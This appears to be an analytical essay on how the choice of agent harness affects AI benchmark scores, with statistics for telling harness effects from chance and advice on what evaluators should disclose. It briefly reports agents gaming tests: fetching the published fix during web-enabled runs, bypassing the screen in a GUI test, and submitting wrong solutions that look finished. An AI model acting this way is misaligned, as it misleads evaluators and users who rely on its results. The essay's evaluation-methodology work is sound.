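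*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The shares for model and harness make the differences sound smaller than they are, because pass/fail results vary so much between tasks and runs. The harness's 0.3% corresponds to average pass rates ranging from 92.2% to 95.2%, and the model's 2.7% to a range of 88.5% to 97.1%. About 65% of the variance was unexplained. It includes both chance and any tasks that happened to suit a particular model or harness, which can't be separated because each combination attempted each task only once.

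*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant when emails and listings conflict. The average score across 18 models was between 42.2% and 44.7% in each of the five harnesses. But a typical model scored 8.3 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. The averages don't show this difference because a harness that raises one model's score can lower another's. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2%, although the two were within 4 points in every other harness.

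Some of the 8.3 points must be due to chance, since the best of five scores will be above the worst even if the harnesses are equally good. Each score is based on 900 attempts. If these are independent, chance variation between runs gives the score a standard error of at most

√(0.25 / 900) ≈ 1.7 points

If five harnesses were equally good, the gap between their highest and lowest scores would average about 2.3 standard errors by chance, or at most 3.9 points. The typical gap in ShellBench is about twice that, so the choice of harness probably mattered for many models.

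### Why some effects are large

Other coding studies found much larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which scores ranged over 23.8 points across six harnesses and another in which they ranged over 27.4 points across five. In the second study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the software that connects it to the test) and 73.4% with a full one. A comparison like this partly measures how well someone connected each harness.

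In Liu and Han's results, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the cut-off contributed to OpenCode's lower score, though chance could also explain the increase (*p* = 0.076).

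These cases resemble the large effects in games, where a harness often left out facts, discarded the model's reasoning or lacked an action. Coding harnesses usually have much more in common in what they let an agent do. An agent with a command line can read any file, change it and run the tests, so it doesn't need a special editing tool. When Liu and Han removed either the shell or the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hardest tasks stayed within one task of its usual range, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same work.

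A model's strength is a less reliable predictor of how much the harness will affect its score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied most across harnesses, from 84.1% to 91.6%. But in ShellBench, the median spread was 9.6 points for the five strongest models and 6.2 for the five weakest. Scores close to 0% or 100% also leave less room for a harness to change them.

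Familiarity with an interface seems to matter most after narrow training. Besides the PIPE results, Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the base models' scores varied far less. General models don't consistently do best in their developer's own harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the hardest 45 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. All five GPT models in ShellBench scored lowest in Claude Code, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored only slightly higher in OpenAI's Codex (56.8%) than in Claude Code (56.6%).

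A score through one interface is therefore most likely to predict the score through another when both give the model the same facts and equivalent actions, and when training has not made the model dependent on one of them. None of these coding and everyday-task studies compared a screen with typed commands, so the small differences they found are not evidence that a command-line score predicts performance through a GUI. On desktop programs, the same model's results differed by up to 35 points between the command line and the GUI.

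### Telling a harness effect from chance

In a matched comparison of two harnesses, only the tasks with different results help to show which harness is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. On 45 tasks, a 13% rate of changed results gives about six such tasks. Even if all six favour the same harness, a split that one-sided has a probability of

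2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

under pure chance. A split of five to one has a probability of about 22%, so it is hardly evidence at all.

Repeated runs make the comparison more precise. If a task passes with probability *p*, two runs of it disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single result. A tester can therefore estimate the effect of chance from the share *f* of results that change when the same harness runs again. If both harnesses have about the same *f* and each runs *k* times on *N* tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about

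√(*f* / (*kN*))

With *f* = 0.13 and 45 tasks, this is 5.4 points for one run each and 2.7 points for four. It covers only chance variation between runs, so generalising to new tasks also requires allowing for the choice of tasks.

One extra run can change whether a tester reports a harness effect. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In a second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

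The share of results that change on a rerun also gives a baseline for changing the harness. If a task passes with probability *p* in one harness and *q* in the other, runs in different harnesses disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average rate of disagreement for reruns in the two harnesses gives

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

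We would expect equal rates of changed results, such as 13% for both, if the harnesses were equally good on every task. But modest differences between harnesses have little effect on the rate because they are squared. A harness that lowered the chance of success by 10 points on every task would raise the rate of changed results by only 1 point, which 45 tasks are too few to detect. The close pass rates on the larger set are better evidence that the harnesses perform similarly.

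### Choosing an interface for each purpose

To test for dangerous capabilities, evaluators should use the most helpful interface that a misuser could plausibly have, including direct commands and the developer's own memory settings. They should also try several harnesses. On ShellBench's tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code but 64.7% in another harness, Hermes. The highest of several scores is probably partly luck, so evaluators should rerun the best configuration and use the new result. If the harm would require operating a particular website through its graphical interface, they should test that too, because success with typed commands might not carry over.

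Buyers should test the whole system with the permissions and limits it will have in use, and check how consistent it is. In ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, but all three passed in 26.5%. The last figure is the most relevant to someone who plans to send the agent's emails without reading them.

Harnesses with similar pass rates can fail in different ways. Vats and Golev found that Goose, an open-source coding harness, usually stopped when it got stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns. A wrong solution that looks finished is harder to catch than a reported failure.

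To compare models, a tester should run all of them in the same set of harnesses and report the ranking in each. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra came first in two harnesses, Claude Fable 5.2 in two and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. Their overall averages were within 1.1 points, close enough to call a tie. If a model may have trained on the test's interface, the tester can rename the actions, as PIPE does, to check whether the model's score depends on the old names. To compare screen skills, the tester should block ways of doing the task without the screen and check the transcripts for shortcuts.

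### What to disclose

Vats and Golev recommend that leaderboards compare model-harness pairs and publish token use, running time and the full harness settings with each score. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies coding harnesses along 12 dimensions, such as whether the user or the model controls the loop, which provides a vocabulary for describing these settings. Most of the items below would also help readers judge whether a score carries over to another interface.

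| What to publish with a score | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and tasks | OSWorld's developers changed most task instructions in July 2025 and about 10% more later, according to Epoch AI |
| What the harness shows, keeps and discards | GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on whether the harness kept its reasoning |
| Which actions the agent could take, and which it used | Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often bypassed the screen |
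| Limits on steps, time and response length | OpenCode did not continue responses that reached the length limit |
| Internet access | In early runs by Liu and Han with web access, 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix |
| Number of runs, and any excluded or repeated attempts | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed a significant harness effect in one run but not over two |
| Records of individual runs | Archived records reproduce the pass rates of Koc and colleagues for only 79 of 94 combinations of model and harness |

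Testers should also disclose any connection to the products they compare. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw is one of the five harnesses in ShellBench. The paper rightly states this connection, although the scores show no obvious favouritism. OpenClaw came third on average, 1.8 points behind the leader.
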